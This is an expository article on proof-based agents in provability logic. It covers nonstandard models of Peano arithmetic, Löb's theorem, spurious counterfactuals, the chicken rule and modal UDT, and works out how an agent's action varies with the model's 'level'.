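# How proof-based agents behave in nonstandard models of arithmetic

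## Peano arithmetic and the models in which it is inconsistent

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A proof-based agent is a program that chooses its action by searching for proofs in PA about what its actions lead to. Any such program takes only one action in reality. But PA's axioms are also true in structures other than the natural numbers, and in some of these structures the same program takes a different action. That action matters even though the agent never really takes it, because PA can prove only what is true in every structure where its axioms are true, and the agent acts only on what PA can prove.

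The logic behind this is old, mostly from between 1930 and 1955, and the agents need only a small part of it.

### Axioms, models and coded proofs

The language of PA has symbols for zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication. PA is first-order, meaning that its variables range over numbers and not over sets of numbers. A few axioms establish that zero is not a successor, that different numbers have different successors, and that addition and multiplication follow their usual step-by-step rules. The remaining axioms are the induction axioms, one for each formula φ(x) in the language: if φ holds of 0, and holds of x+1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

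A model of PA is a collection of objects, with a zero and operations for successor, addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers form the standard model. Every model contains a copy of them, consisting of its zero, the successor of zero, and so on. A nonstandard model also has other elements, each larger than every ordinary number.

A model with one nonstandard number w has infinitely many. It also contains w+1 and w−1, which are nonstandard too, so w belongs to a chain that is endless in both directions. The number w+w is too large to be in that chain and lies in a higher one, while half of w (rounded if necessary) lies in a lower one. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, an expository dialogue, extends this reasoning to show that the ordinary numbers come first, followed by copies of the integers arranged in the order of the rational numbers.

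We can't add an axiom that excludes the nonstandard numbers, because no formula of the language separates them from the ordinary numbers. Suppose some formula were true of exactly the ordinary numbers. It would be true of 0, and true of x+1 whenever it was true of x, so the induction axiom for that formula would make it true of every number in the model, including the nonstandard ones. Baez and Weiss conclude in *A Conversation about Nonstandard Models of Peano Arithmetic* that if our own "standard" numbers were really nonstandard, we could not tell by any arithmetical test.

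By Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves a sentence if and only if the sentence is true in every model of PA. So one model in which φ is false is enough to show that PA does not prove φ. An equivalent form of the theorem is that if no contradiction follows from a set of axioms, the axioms have a model.

PA can also express facts about its own proofs, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and a number can encode any finite string. Under a fixed code, we can check mechanically whether the number x encodes a correct PA proof of the sentence with code y, and an arithmetical formula, Prf(x, y), expresses this relation. For any pair of ordinary numbers, PA proves Prf(x, y) if the pair passes the check and ¬Prf(x, y) if it fails. We write □φ for the sentence "there is an x such that Prf(x, the code of φ)" and read it as "PA proves φ". If ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1, then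 □⊥ is the sentence that PA is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ is the sentence that PA is consistent.

### What PA proves about halting and about its own proofs

If a program really halts, PA proves that it halts and proves what it outputs, however long the program takes. For example, if a program halts at step 97, the record of those 97 steps is a finite calculation, and each line can be verified in PA. PA can also prove that some programs run forever, but it cannot prove this for every program that does, because a program that runs forever has no finite record to check.

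A search for a proof of φ is itself a program of this kind. It tries 0, 1, 2 and so on and stops at the first number that encodes a proof of φ. Three rules about □ follow from this or from similar bookkeeping. They are the conditions that Martin Löb formulated in the 1950s, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*:

- (C1) If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- (C2) PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
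- (C3) PA proves □φ → □□φ.

C1 is the halting fact applied to proof search. C2 holds because one can join two proofs end to end. C3 is C1 stated as a theorem of PA.

One might expect PA to prove □φ → φ as well, since whatever PA proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out in every case but the trivial one: if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA already proves φ. The proof needs one more tool, Gödel's diagonal lemma, which supplies for any arithmetical property a sentence that is provably equivalent to "this sentence has the property". Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then:

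1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ (□B → φ).
2. Apply C1 and C2 to the left-to-right half. PA proves □B → □(□B → φ), and by C2 again □B → (□□B → □φ).
3. C3 gives □B → □□B, so PA proves □B → □φ.
4. By the assumption, □φ → φ, so PA proves □B → φ.
5. The sentence in line 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1, so PA proves B, and by C1 it proves □B.
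6. Lines 4 and 5 together give φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥ and be inconsistent.

By Löb's theorem, if PA does not prove φ, then it does not prove □φ → φ either. The completeness theorem then gives a model of PA in which □φ is true and φ is false. So the truth of □φ in some model is no evidence that PA proves φ. PA proves φ exactly when □φ is true in the standard model.

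### A proof that no one could write down

PA is consistent, so by the second incompleteness theorem it does not prove ¬□⊥. The theory PA + □⊥ is therefore also consistent, because if PA could derive ⊥ from □⊥, it would prove ¬□⊥. By the completeness theorem, PA + □⊥ has a model M.

All the axioms of PA are true in M, and so is the sentence "some x encodes a proof of 0 = 1". So M has an element c that satisfies Prf(c, the code of 0 = 1). The number 5 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. PA proves this, and what PA proves is true in M, so c is not 5. The same argument rules out every other ordinary number, so c is nonstandard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* uses the same reasoning, with a different unprovable sentence, to show why such models need elements beyond all the ordinary numbers.

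PA thus proves each sentence on the infinite list "0 does not encode a proof of ⊥", "1 does not encode a proof of ⊥", and so on, but it does not prove the single sentence "no x encodes a proof of ⊥". The list covers only ordinary numbers, while "no x" covers everything in the model. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, uses this gap to argue that the list is the right way to express consistency in PA, and that PA therefore proves its own consistency. His thesis would not affect proof-based agents, because they look for proofs of single sentences.

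Although every line of the supposed proof c passes the check in M, a result of Andrzej Mostowski's partly explains where c goes wrong. *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* (Hamkins, 2018) relies on this result throughout. For any ordinary number k, PA proves that the finitely many PA axioms listed by the k-th stage of a fixed enumeration are consistent. Their consistency therefore holds in M too, so c cannot derive its contradiction from those axioms alone. It must use at least one "axiom" that appears only at a nonstandard stage. This "axiom" is an instance of induction for a "formula" too long for anyone to write out, and is not a real axiom of PA.

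### Running a program inside a model

Arithmetic can express the steps of a computation just as it can express the steps of a proof. One formula can state that a given program has certain contents in its memory after t steps. Hamkins (2022) points out in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension* that it therefore makes sense to speak of running a program inside any model of PA, and of running it there for a nonstandard number of steps.

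A program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts when it finds a proof of 0 = 1, runs forever in the standard model. In M, it passes all the standard numbers without success and then halts at c, or at a smaller nonstandard element if one also encodes such a proof. Since M is a model of PA in which the program halts, PA cannot prove that the program runs forever.

A program that really halts behaves differently. PA proves its output, so by the completeness theorem the output is the same in every model. How, then, can an agent with a definite real action do something else in M? The answer lies in what the agent's instructions ask for. Consider the rule:

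> Output 1 if PA proves 0 = 1. Otherwise output 2.

No ordinary program can reach the "otherwise", because it would first have to finish an endless search. The agents in this literature are therefore idealised. Vladimir Slepnev, whose proposal *A primer on provability logic* takes up, gave them a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a search will ever succeed. One can also skip the program and define the output in arithmetic as 1 if □⊥ is true and 2 if it is false. The real output is 2, but in M it is 1, so PA cannot prove that it is 2. A version that stops searching after a billion steps would halt in reality, and its output would be 2 in every model.

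A program discovered by W. Hugh Woodin shows how much behaviour can vary between models. In the version in Hamkins's 2018 paper, the program looks for a PA proof that its next output will *not* be a certain finite list of numbers followed by nothing more. When it finds such a proof, it prints that list. It then starts a similar search with a smaller set of axioms, and because the set shrinks each time, it can print only finitely often.

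In reality the program prints nothing. If it printed anything, its last printing would contradict the conclusion of the proof that triggered it, but PA proves nothing false about the ordinary numbers. For any finite list, say 7, 3, 12, there is still a model of PA in which the program prints exactly that list. PA cannot prove that the program will not print 7, 3, 12 at its first success and then stop, because such a proof would have made the program print in reality. By the completeness theorem, anything PA cannot disprove happens in some model of PA. Rasmus Blanck and Ali Enayat proved that Woodin's original program prints something in exactly those models where □⊥ is true, so this program, at least, departs from its real behavior only in models where PA is inconsistent.

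### Stronger systems and the level of a model

One can add to PA, as an axiom, the consistency statement that PA cannot prove. The stronger system cannot prove its own consistency either, so one can repeat the step indefinitely. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), a paper about programs that read each other's source code before they play, defines PA+0 as PA and PA+(k+1) as PA+k together with the axiom that PA+k is consistent.

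The axioms that PA+k adds to PA can be replaced by a single one. Write □^k⊥ for ⊥ with k boxes in front, so that □^2⊥ is □□⊥ and □^0⊥ is ⊥. Then PA+k proves the same sentences as PA + ¬□^k⊥. The proof is by induction on k. The claim holds for k = 0 because ¬⊥ adds nothing to PA. Now suppose it holds for some k. Then PA+k is inconsistent exactly when PA proves a contradiction from ¬□^k⊥, that is, when PA proves □^k⊥. In symbols, this is □^(k+1)⊥. So the new axiom in PA+(k+1), that PA+k is consistent, is equivalent to ¬□^(k+1)⊥. It implies the old axiom ¬□^k⊥, because □^k⊥ implies □^(k+1)⊥ (trivially for k = 0, and by C3 for larger k). Hence PA+(k+1) proves the same sentences as PA + ¬□^(k+1)⊥.

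By the same step, the sentence "PA+k proves φ", written □_k φ, is equivalent to □(¬□^k⊥ → φ), so any statement about what the stronger systems prove can be restated in terms of proofs in PA alone.

Since □⊥ implies □□⊥, which implies □□□⊥, and so on, each model of PA has a point in this series where the sentences switch from false to true, unless they are false all the way. Let the *level* of a model be the least ordinary number k for which the sentence "PA+k is inconsistent" is true in it. Put in boxes, a model has level k when □^(k+1)⊥ is true in it and □^k⊥ is false. (The name is a convenience and not a standard term of logic.)

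| Level | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □□□⊥ | The weakest inconsistent system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | true | true | true | PA |
| 1 | false | true | true | PA+1 |
| 2 | false | false | true | PA+2 |
| none | false | false | false | none of them |

In a model of level 0, such as the model M above, PA is inconsistent. Everything follows from a contradiction, so □φ is true for every sentence φ. Searches for a proof of φ and for a proof of ¬φ therefore both succeed.

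In a level 1 model, PA is consistent, meaning that no element of the model, standard or not, encodes a proof of 0 = 1. But □□⊥ is true, so some element encodes a proof of the sentence "PA is inconsistent". These two facts are compatible because a consistent theory can prove something false. PA + □⊥ does this in reality. It is consistent, as the existence of M shows, but it proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that it is inconsistent itself.

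At level 2, PA and PA+1 are both consistent, and PA no longer proves its own inconsistency. It instead proves □□⊥, the sentence that PA proves its own inconsistency. PA+1 also proves □□⊥, because every PA proof is a PA+1 proof. Since □□⊥ is equivalent to the sentence that PA+1 is inconsistent, PA+1 proves its own inconsistency at level 2, just as PA does at level 1. PA+2 is inconsistent at level 2 because its axiom ¬□□⊥ contradicts what PA proves there.

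Löb's theorem implies that models of every level exist. If there were no model of level k, then □^(k+1)⊥ → □^k⊥ would be true in every model, and PA would prove it. That sentence has the form □φ → φ, with □^k⊥ for φ, so by Löb's theorem PA would prove □^k⊥. But □^k⊥ is false of the ordinary numbers, and PA proves nothing false of them. The levels make the agents tractable, since one can calculate an agent's action at each level from the levels below it.

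### Nonstandard models without a level, and the real consistency of PA

Every model that has a level is nonstandard, but some nonstandard models have no level. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* give the classic construction. It starts with all the sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers, then adds a new name c and the sentences 0 < c, 1 < c, 2 < c and so on. Any finite set of these sentences is true of the ordinary numbers if c names a large enough one. By the compactness theorem, which follows from completeness because a proof uses only finitely many premises, the whole collection also has a model. In that model c is larger than every ordinary number, but the same sentences of arithmetic are true as in the standard model. These include ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥ and so on, so the model has no level. An agent defined by an arithmetical formula takes its real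 action there.

The models in which PA is inconsistent give no reason to suspect that it really is. They could not exist if PA were inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory has no models. The second incompleteness theorem limits what PA can prove about itself, but it does not rule out other arguments for PA's consistency. The simplest is that the axioms are true of the natural numbers and the rules of logic preserve truth, so PA cannot prove 0 = 1, which is false. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) points out that this argument is unavailable to a finitist, who does not accept the natural numbers as a completed whole. A finitist would need another argument, such as Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof, which extends induction beyond the natural numbers to an infinite ordinal called ε₀.

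In September 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson announced that he was writing up a proof that PA is inconsistent. *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* (2011), a blog post, reported the announcement. Unlike the proofs of inconsistency that exist only in nonstandard models, Nelson's was meant to be an actual derivation, with an ordinary number for its code, that other people could read line by line. Others did read it, and according to Baez and Weiss, Terence Tao found the mistake and Nelson quickly admitted it.

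## Agents that choose by searching for proofs

The standard test case for a proof-based agent is the five-and-ten problem. The agent may take either five dollars or ten dollars, and it prefers more money to less. If A stands for the action it takes and U for the number of dollars it gets, the agent's world is a program of two lines:

```
if A = five, then U = 5
if A = ten,  then U = 10
```

The agent has the source code of both this program and itself. (A program can contain a description of its own text through quining, the programming counterpart of the diagonal lemma.) For each action a, the agent searches for a PA proof of a sentence of the form "A = a → U = u", then takes the action with the highest u. The proofs we want it to find exist, since "A = five → U = 5" and "A = ten → U = 10" both follow from the world's code, whatever the agent's own code is.

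*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains that the agents search for proofs because the aim is to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by logical deduction. Running the world's program once with each action plugged in would be easier. But if the world contains a simulation of the agent, a proof about A covers the simulation too, and nobody has to tell the agent where the simulation is. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should pick the policy that would have the best expected results if the agent's algorithm always followed it.

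### How a proof can make itself true

The problem arises because the arrow is a material conditional. "A = ten → U = 0" is false only if the agent takes the ten and does not end up with 0, so it is true of any agent that takes the five. If PA proves A ≠ ten, it also proves "A = ten → U = u" for every u, including 0. Such a sentence is a spurious counterfactual, meaning that it is provable but does not describe what would happen if the agent took the ten. An agent that first finds a proof of the sentence with U = 0 will compare 0 with 5 and take the five, which makes A ≠ ten true, and no step of the reasoning was false.

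This would do no harm if PA had no way to prove A ≠ ten in the first place, but Löb's theorem can supply the proof. Here is a concrete version of a derivation that Benson-Tilsen gives. Suppose the agent can learn, for any sentence, whether PA proves it. For each action a, it tries the amounts 0, 5 and 10 in that order and records the first u for which PA proves "A = a → U = u". It then takes the action with the higher record, or the five if there is a tie. Now argue inside PA:

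1. Assume □(A = five).
2. The agent takes only one action, so □(A ≠ ten).
3. It follows that □(A = ten → U = 0).
4. The agent tries 0 first, so it records 0 for the ten.
5. For the five it records 0 or 5, because "A = five → U = 5" is provable and stops the search there at the latest.
6. The record for the five is at least as high, and ties go to the five, so A = five.

So PA proves □(A = five) → A = five. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A = five. Everything PA proves is true of the ordinary numbers, so the agent takes the five.

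Step 4 depends on the search order. We can infer "the agent acts on it" from "there is a proof" only because PA can prove the order in which the agent tries the amounts. Benson-Tilsen flags steps of this kind and observes that they cannot always work. Otherwise a parallel argument would prove A = ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

Even the tie-breaking rule matters, because of how the agent behaves in nonstandard models. Suppose ties go to the ten, but the agent still takes the five. Then it has recorded 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, so PA proves "A = ten → U = 0". PA also proves "A = ten → U = 10", so it proves A ≠ ten. But in a model of level 0, where every sentence is provable, the agent records 0 for both actions and takes the ten, so PA does not prove A ≠ ten. This contradiction shows that the agent actually takes the ten.

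A spurious proof can also mislead an agent that has no special powers. Benja Fallenstein first raised the problem, and Vladimir Slepnev constructed a case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). In his example, the agent's action A gives utility U = 5 if A = 1 and U = 10 otherwise. The agent receives a proof from a separate program, Q. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it solves the problem itself. Q searches all proofs for a proof of sentence X: "If A = 1 then U = 5, and if A ≠ 1 then U is at most 5."

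If PA proves X, then Q finds the proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. X is then true, with its second half holding vacuously because A ≠ 1 is false. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, X. Q therefore finds a valid proof of X, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

Slepnev designed Q to mislead the agent, but he points out that the same thing could happen by accident. Suppose the world's program does a long calculation before it returns 10. The natural proof that 10 is available has to work through that calculation, while the proof of X doesn't and can be short. A search that began with the actions likely to have short proofs might find the spurious proof first.

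### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov formulated a remedy in April 2011: "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev built it into the agent of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* later that year:

```
1. For each action a, in a fixed order:
       if PA proves "A ≠ a", take a at once.
2. For each action a:
       find a u such that PA proves "A = a → U = u".
       If some action has no such u, give up.
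3. Take the action with the highest u from step 2.
```

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Suppose PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, and take the first such a in the order. By step 1 the agent takes a, so "A ≠ a" is false. But PA is sound, so everything it proves is true of the ordinary numbers. Therefore PA proves no such sentence, and in reality the agent always gets past step 1.

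The proof requires the system to be sound, not just consistent. Slepnev first wrote that triggering the rule would make the system inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. He gives no example of the difference, but one is PA + □⊥, which is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Suppose an agent with two actions uses this system in place of PA. The system proves that it proves everything, including "A ≠ first action". It therefore proves that the agent immediately takes the first action, and so it proves "A ≠ second action". But it doesn't actually prove "A ≠ first action", since it would then be inconsistent. The agent therefore passes over the first action and finds the proof of "A ≠ second action", which triggers the rule and makes it take the second action.

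For an agent that uses PA, step 2 now finds only the right amounts. If PA proved both "A = ten → U = 10" and "A = ten → U = 0", it would prove A ≠ ten, which we have just ruled out. The agent finds that taking the five gives 5 and taking the ten gives 10, so it takes the ten.

Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000, and a second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor foresees that the agent will take only the second box. The world's program makes the prediction by calling the agent's code, so PA proves that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000. By the same argument, the agent finds no other amounts, so it takes only the second box.

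An earlier design stopped at a maximum proof length to avoid searching forever, but that limit was an arbitrary constant, not determined by the world's program. Slepnev's agent instead uses its halting oracle only as a provability oracle, to check whether PA proves a given sentence. Barasz and colleagues note that Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of bounded length, so ordinary programs with suitable limits can behave in the same way as agents of this general kind, without an oracle.

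The oracle also prevents PA from proving what the agent chooses. PA can prove each "yes" of the oracle, by C1, but it cannot prove any "no". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every φ, so ¬□φ implies ¬□⊥, and a proof of ¬□φ would yield a proof of PA's consistency. The agent gets past step 1 only after a "no" for every action. PA therefore cannot prove that the agent gets past step 1, and in models of level 0 the agent does not.

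### When an agent knows its own search order

Benson-Tilsen has reservations about the chicken rule because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, it might delete the rule if it could edit its code, and the rule does not extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities. His main result, however, is that only this rule works for one class of simple agents.

These agents have finitely many actions a₁, …, aₙ. Each action aᵢ has a true outcome uᵢ that depends only on the action, and PA proves "A = aᵢ → U = uᵢ". The agent has an oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, it has a list of all the possible outcomes in some order, and it records the first one it can prove, as in the five-and-ten example above. It then takes the action with the highest recorded outcome, breaking ties in favor of the highest-numbered action. Let fᵢ be the first outcome on the list for aᵢ.

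The agent always records either fᵢ or uᵢ for aᵢ. If it stopped at some other outcome y, PA would prove both "A = aᵢ → U = y" and "A = aᵢ → U = uᵢ", and therefore A ≠ aᵢ. PA would then also prove "A = aᵢ → U = fᵢ", so the agent would have stopped at fᵢ.

The main step uses Löb's theorem again. Suppose that for some other action aₖ, both fₖ and uₖ beat fᵢ, either by being higher or by winning the tie. Working in PA, assume □(A ≠ aᵢ). Then the agent records fᵢ for aᵢ. For aₖ it records fₖ or uₖ, and both beat fᵢ, so A ≠ aᵢ. PA therefore proves □(A ≠ aᵢ) → A ≠ aᵢ. By Löb's theorem, PA also proves A ≠ aᵢ, so the agent never takes aᵢ, however high uᵢ is.

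Suppose we have to fix the lists without knowing the true outcomes. Let aᵢ be the action with the lowest first outcome (the lowest-numbered one if several share it), and suppose some possible outcome y is higher than fᵢ. In a world where another action aₖ yields y, both fₖ and uₖ beat fᵢ. The agent then refuses aᵢ even if aᵢ yields far more than y. To avoid this, we have to begin every list with something no outcome can beat. Benson-Tilsen uses a formal symbol ∞ for this.

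An agent with ∞ first in every list is in effect playing chicken. If PA proved A ≠ aᵢ, it would also prove "A = aᵢ → U = ∞", so the agent would record ∞ for aᵢ. The agent would then take some action with ∞ as its record, an action that PA proves it does not take. Since PA is sound, this never happens. The agent records only true outcomes and takes the best action.

The argument that no other lists work assumes that there is always an outcome higher than y. Benson-Tilsen also states the result for problems with a highest possible outcome, where it would require every list to start with that outcome. This version has a counterexample that the paper does not consider. In the counterexample, there are two actions, the outcomes are 0 and 10, and ties go to action 2. The list for action 1 is 10, 0, and the list for action 2 is 0, 10.

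- If both actions yield the same, any choice is optimal.
- If only action 1 yields 10, the agent records 10 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and takes action 1.
- If only action 2 yields 10, suppose that the agent took action 1. It would have needed a record of 10 for action 1, which really yields 0. PA would then prove A ≠ 1, and that would be false. So the agent takes action 2.

This agent does as well as possible in every case, although one of its lists begins with the worst outcome. The uniqueness result therefore holds only when payoffs have no upper bound.

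### Modal agents and the fixed-point theorem

The agents so far learn about the world and about themselves only by asking what PA proves. Barasz and colleagues used this restriction to define modal agents. A modal agent's action is given by a formula in which every reference to the world or to the agent itself stands inside a □. Slepnev carried UDT over into the same framework, writing as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. (The post is from 2014, and the later date comes from a move between forums.)

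A modal decision problem has one formula for each outcome, giving the conditions on the agent's action under which that outcome occurs. PA must prove that exactly one outcome occurs. The action may appear outside a □ in these formulas as well as inside one, because the world's program can run the agent and use its output. The agent cannot also run the world's program without starting an infinite regress. If the action never appears inside a □, the problem is extensional, meaning that the outcome depends only on the action taken.

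For the five-and-ten problem, let a be the sentence "the agent takes the ten" and u the sentence "the agent gets ten dollars". The world is defined by u ↔ a. A simple modal agent takes the ten exactly when PA proves that doing so gets it ten dollars, so the agent is defined by a ↔ □(a → u). Each definition refers to the other sentence, and it is not obvious that together they determine whether a and u are true.

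The fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees that these self-referential definitions have solutions. Let F(p) be a formula built from p, ⊥, □ and the usual connectives, with every p inside a □. Then there is a sentence H, built only from ⊥, □ and the connectives, for which PA proves H ↔ F(H). A program can compute H from F, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. The theorem also holds for several formulas that refer to one another, so it covers agents with many actions. Every p must be inside a □ because p ↔ ¬p has no solution and every sentence solves p ↔ p.

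Uniqueness follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves H ↔ F(H) and J ↔ F(J). If □(H ↔ J), then H and J are interchangeable inside any □, so F(H) ↔ F(J), and therefore H ↔ J. PA thus proves □(H ↔ J) → (H ↔ J), and by Löb's theorem it proves H ↔ J.

In the five-and-ten problem we can substitute a for u, which gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since a → a is a tautology, the solution is ⊤, the true sentence, and the agent takes the ten. cousin_it works out what the same agent does in four small worlds:

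| World | Solution for a | Real action | Is u true in reality? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u is always true | ⊤ | does a | yes |
| u is always false | □⊥ | does not do a | no |
| u ↔ a | ⊤ | does a | yes |
| u ↔ ¬a | □⊥ | does not do a | yes |

The agent makes u true wherever that is possible. In the last world, a → ¬a is equivalent to ¬a, so the definition becomes a ↔ □¬a. This is the chicken rule on its own, where the agent does a exactly if PA proves that it does not. The sentence □⊥ solves this if □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. The left-to-right direction holds because an inconsistent PA proves everything, and the other direction is the second incompleteness theorem, which PA can itself prove.

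### Modal UDT

Modal UDT extends this simple agent to any finite number of actions and outcomes:

```
For each outcome u, from best to worst:
    For each action a, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "A = a → U = u", take a and stop.
If nothing has turned up, take the default action.
```

One can write the whole procedure as a modal formula. Suppose there are two actions, a and ¬a, with ¬a as the default, and two outcomes, u and ¬u, of which u is better. If the agent tries a first, it does a exactly when

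□(a → u) ∨ (□(a → ¬u) ∧ ¬□(¬a → u)).

So the agent does a if a provably leads to the good outcome, or if a provably leads to the bad outcome and ¬a does not provably lead to the good one.

The search order has the same effect as a chicken rule, which the procedure lacks. If PA proved A ≠ a, it would also prove "A = a → U = u" for the best outcome u. The agent would find this proof in the first round, while looking for the best outcome, and would take a unless an earlier action had already stopped the search. The 2011 agent needed an explicit rule because it looked for only one u per action, and that u might have been bad. The modal agent, however, needs a finite list of outcomes, or at least a best outcome to start from.

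Some spurious counterfactuals remain. Fallenstein pointed out in a comment on the post that if modal UDT tries the ten before the five, PA proves that it takes the ten. PA therefore proves A ≠ five, and with it the spurious "A = five → U = 10". This does no harm, because whenever PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, the search stops in the first round, at an action b that PA proves leads to the best outcome. The agent takes b, and since PA is sound, it really gets the best outcome.

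If modal UDT tries the five first, it starts by checking whether PA proves "A = five → U = 10". Since taking the five gives U = 5, PA proves this exactly when it proves A ≠ five. If PA doesn't prove it, the agent next checks "A = ten → U = 10", which PA does prove, and takes the ten. The agent therefore takes the five exactly when □(A ≠ five), which is equivalent to □⊥ by the fixed-point calculation above. It still takes the ten in reality, but PA can no longer prove that it does.

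## Calculating the agent's action level by level

If modal UDT tries the five first, the formula □⊥ gives its action in every model of PA. The agent takes the five at level 0, where □⊥ is true, and the ten at every other level and in models without a level. One can also get this result without finding the formula, because the agent's definition fixes its action at level 0, the action at level 0 fixes the action at level 1, and so on.

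### Sentences whose truth depends only on the level

The formulas of provability logic can contain letters such as p, which stand for arbitrary sentences of arithmetic. A formula without letters, such as ¬□□⊥ or □(□⊥ → ⊥), is a single sentence of arithmetic. *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (Čačić and Kovač, 2013) states the normal form theorem, which says that every letterless formula is equivalent to a Boolean combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, built using only "and", "or" and "not". PA proves the equivalence, so it holds in every model of PA.

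A model's level determines which of these building blocks are true in it, because □^j⊥ is true at levels 0 to j−1 and false at level j and above. Two models of the same level therefore agree on every letterless formula, so we can say that such a formula is true "at level 3" without specifying a model. For example, □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥ is true only at level 1.

Any combination contains only finitely many building blocks. If □^K⊥ is the longest of them, they are all false from level K up, as they are in the standard model and every other model without a level. So a letterless formula has its real truth value at every level from K up and in every model without a level. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of a more general result for formulas with letters. Such a formula is true of the ordinary numbers under every reading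 of its letters exactly when it is true from some point on along certain infinite chains.

The normal form theorem applies to modal agents because the fixed-point theorem turns a self-referential definition into a letterless solution. We don't have to compute the solution, because its existence is enough to show that the agent takes the same action in all models of the same level.

### The rule for □

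The calculation needs one rule:

> At level n, □φ is true exactly when φ is true at every level below n.

There are no levels below 0, so every □φ is true at level 0, as it should be where PA is inconsistent. To derive the rule for the other levels, we need a version of Löb's theorem that PA itself proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as □(□ψ → ψ) → □ψ, for any sentence ψ.

Suppose first that φ is true in every model of level below n.

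1. These are exactly the models in which □^n⊥ is true, so □^n⊥ → φ is true in every model of PA.
2. By the completeness theorem, PA proves □^n⊥ → φ.
3. By C1 and C2, PA proves □^(n+1)⊥ → □φ.
4. At level n, □^(n+1)⊥ is true, so □φ is true.

Now suppose instead that φ is false in every model of some level m below n.

1. The sentence □^(m+1)⊥ → □^m⊥ is false at level m and true in all other models. Since φ is false at level m, the sentence φ → (□^(m+1)⊥ → □^m⊥) is true in every model, and PA proves it.
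2. By C1 and C2, PA proves □φ → □(□^(m+1)⊥ → □^m⊥).
3. The right-hand side has the form □(□ψ → ψ), with □^m⊥ for ψ. By the version of Löb's theorem above, PA proves □φ → □^(m+1)⊥.
4. Since m+1 is at most n, □^(m+1)⊥ is false at level n, so □φ is false.

A letterless φ has one truth value at each level, so one of the two cases always applies. The second case also covers models without a level, where every □^(m+1)⊥ is false. In those models, □φ is true exactly when φ is true at every level.

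The two derivations also show why the normal form theorem is true. If m is the lowest level at which φ is false, then PA proves both directions of □φ ↔ □^(m+1)⊥. If φ is true at every level, then PA proves φ, and □φ is equivalent to ⊤. One can replace every box in a letterless formula this way, starting with the innermost. For example, ¬□⊥ is false at level 0, so □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥.

For the stronger systems, □_k φ is equivalent to □(¬□^k⊥ → φ). The sentence ¬□^k⊥ is false below level k, so the conditional inside the box is true there. Therefore □_k φ is true at level n exactly when φ is true at every level from k to n−1. If n ≤ k, there are no such levels, so □_k φ is true whatever φ is.

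For example, suppose an agent is defined by a ↔ □¬a. At level 0, □¬a is true, so the agent does a. At every higher level, □¬a is false because ¬a is false at level 0, so the agent does not do a. The solution is therefore □⊥, as cousin_it found by algebra.

### The chicken rule with N actions

Take an agent that begins with the chicken rule and checks its actions in the order 1 to N. For N = 3, the rule for □ gives this table:

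| Level | □(A ≠ 1) | □(A ≠ 2) | □(A ≠ 3) | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | true | true | true | 1 |
| 1 | false | true | true | 2 |
| 2 | false | false | true | 3 |
| 3 and above, or none | false | false | false | whatever the agent's ordinary reasoning selects |

At level 0 everything is provable, including A ≠ 1. The agent checks action 1 first, so it takes action 1.

At level 1, a sentence is provable if it is true at level 0. The agent took action 1 at level 0, so A ≠ 2 is provable but A ≠ 1 is not. The agent therefore skips action 1 and takes action 2.

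The agent takes action 1 at one of the two levels below level 2 and action 2 at the other. Only A ≠ 3 is true at both, so the agent takes action 3 at level 2.

At level 3, each action has occurred at some lower level, so PA proves none of the three sentences and the chicken rule does nothing. The agent then compares the outcomes it can prove. The same is true at all higher levels and in models without a level.

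With N actions, the agent takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1, and so on up to action N at level N−1. From level N on, it chooses by its ordinary reasoning. Its choices at the first N levels depend only on the order in which it checks the actions, so they are the same in the five-and-ten problem and Newcomb's problem.

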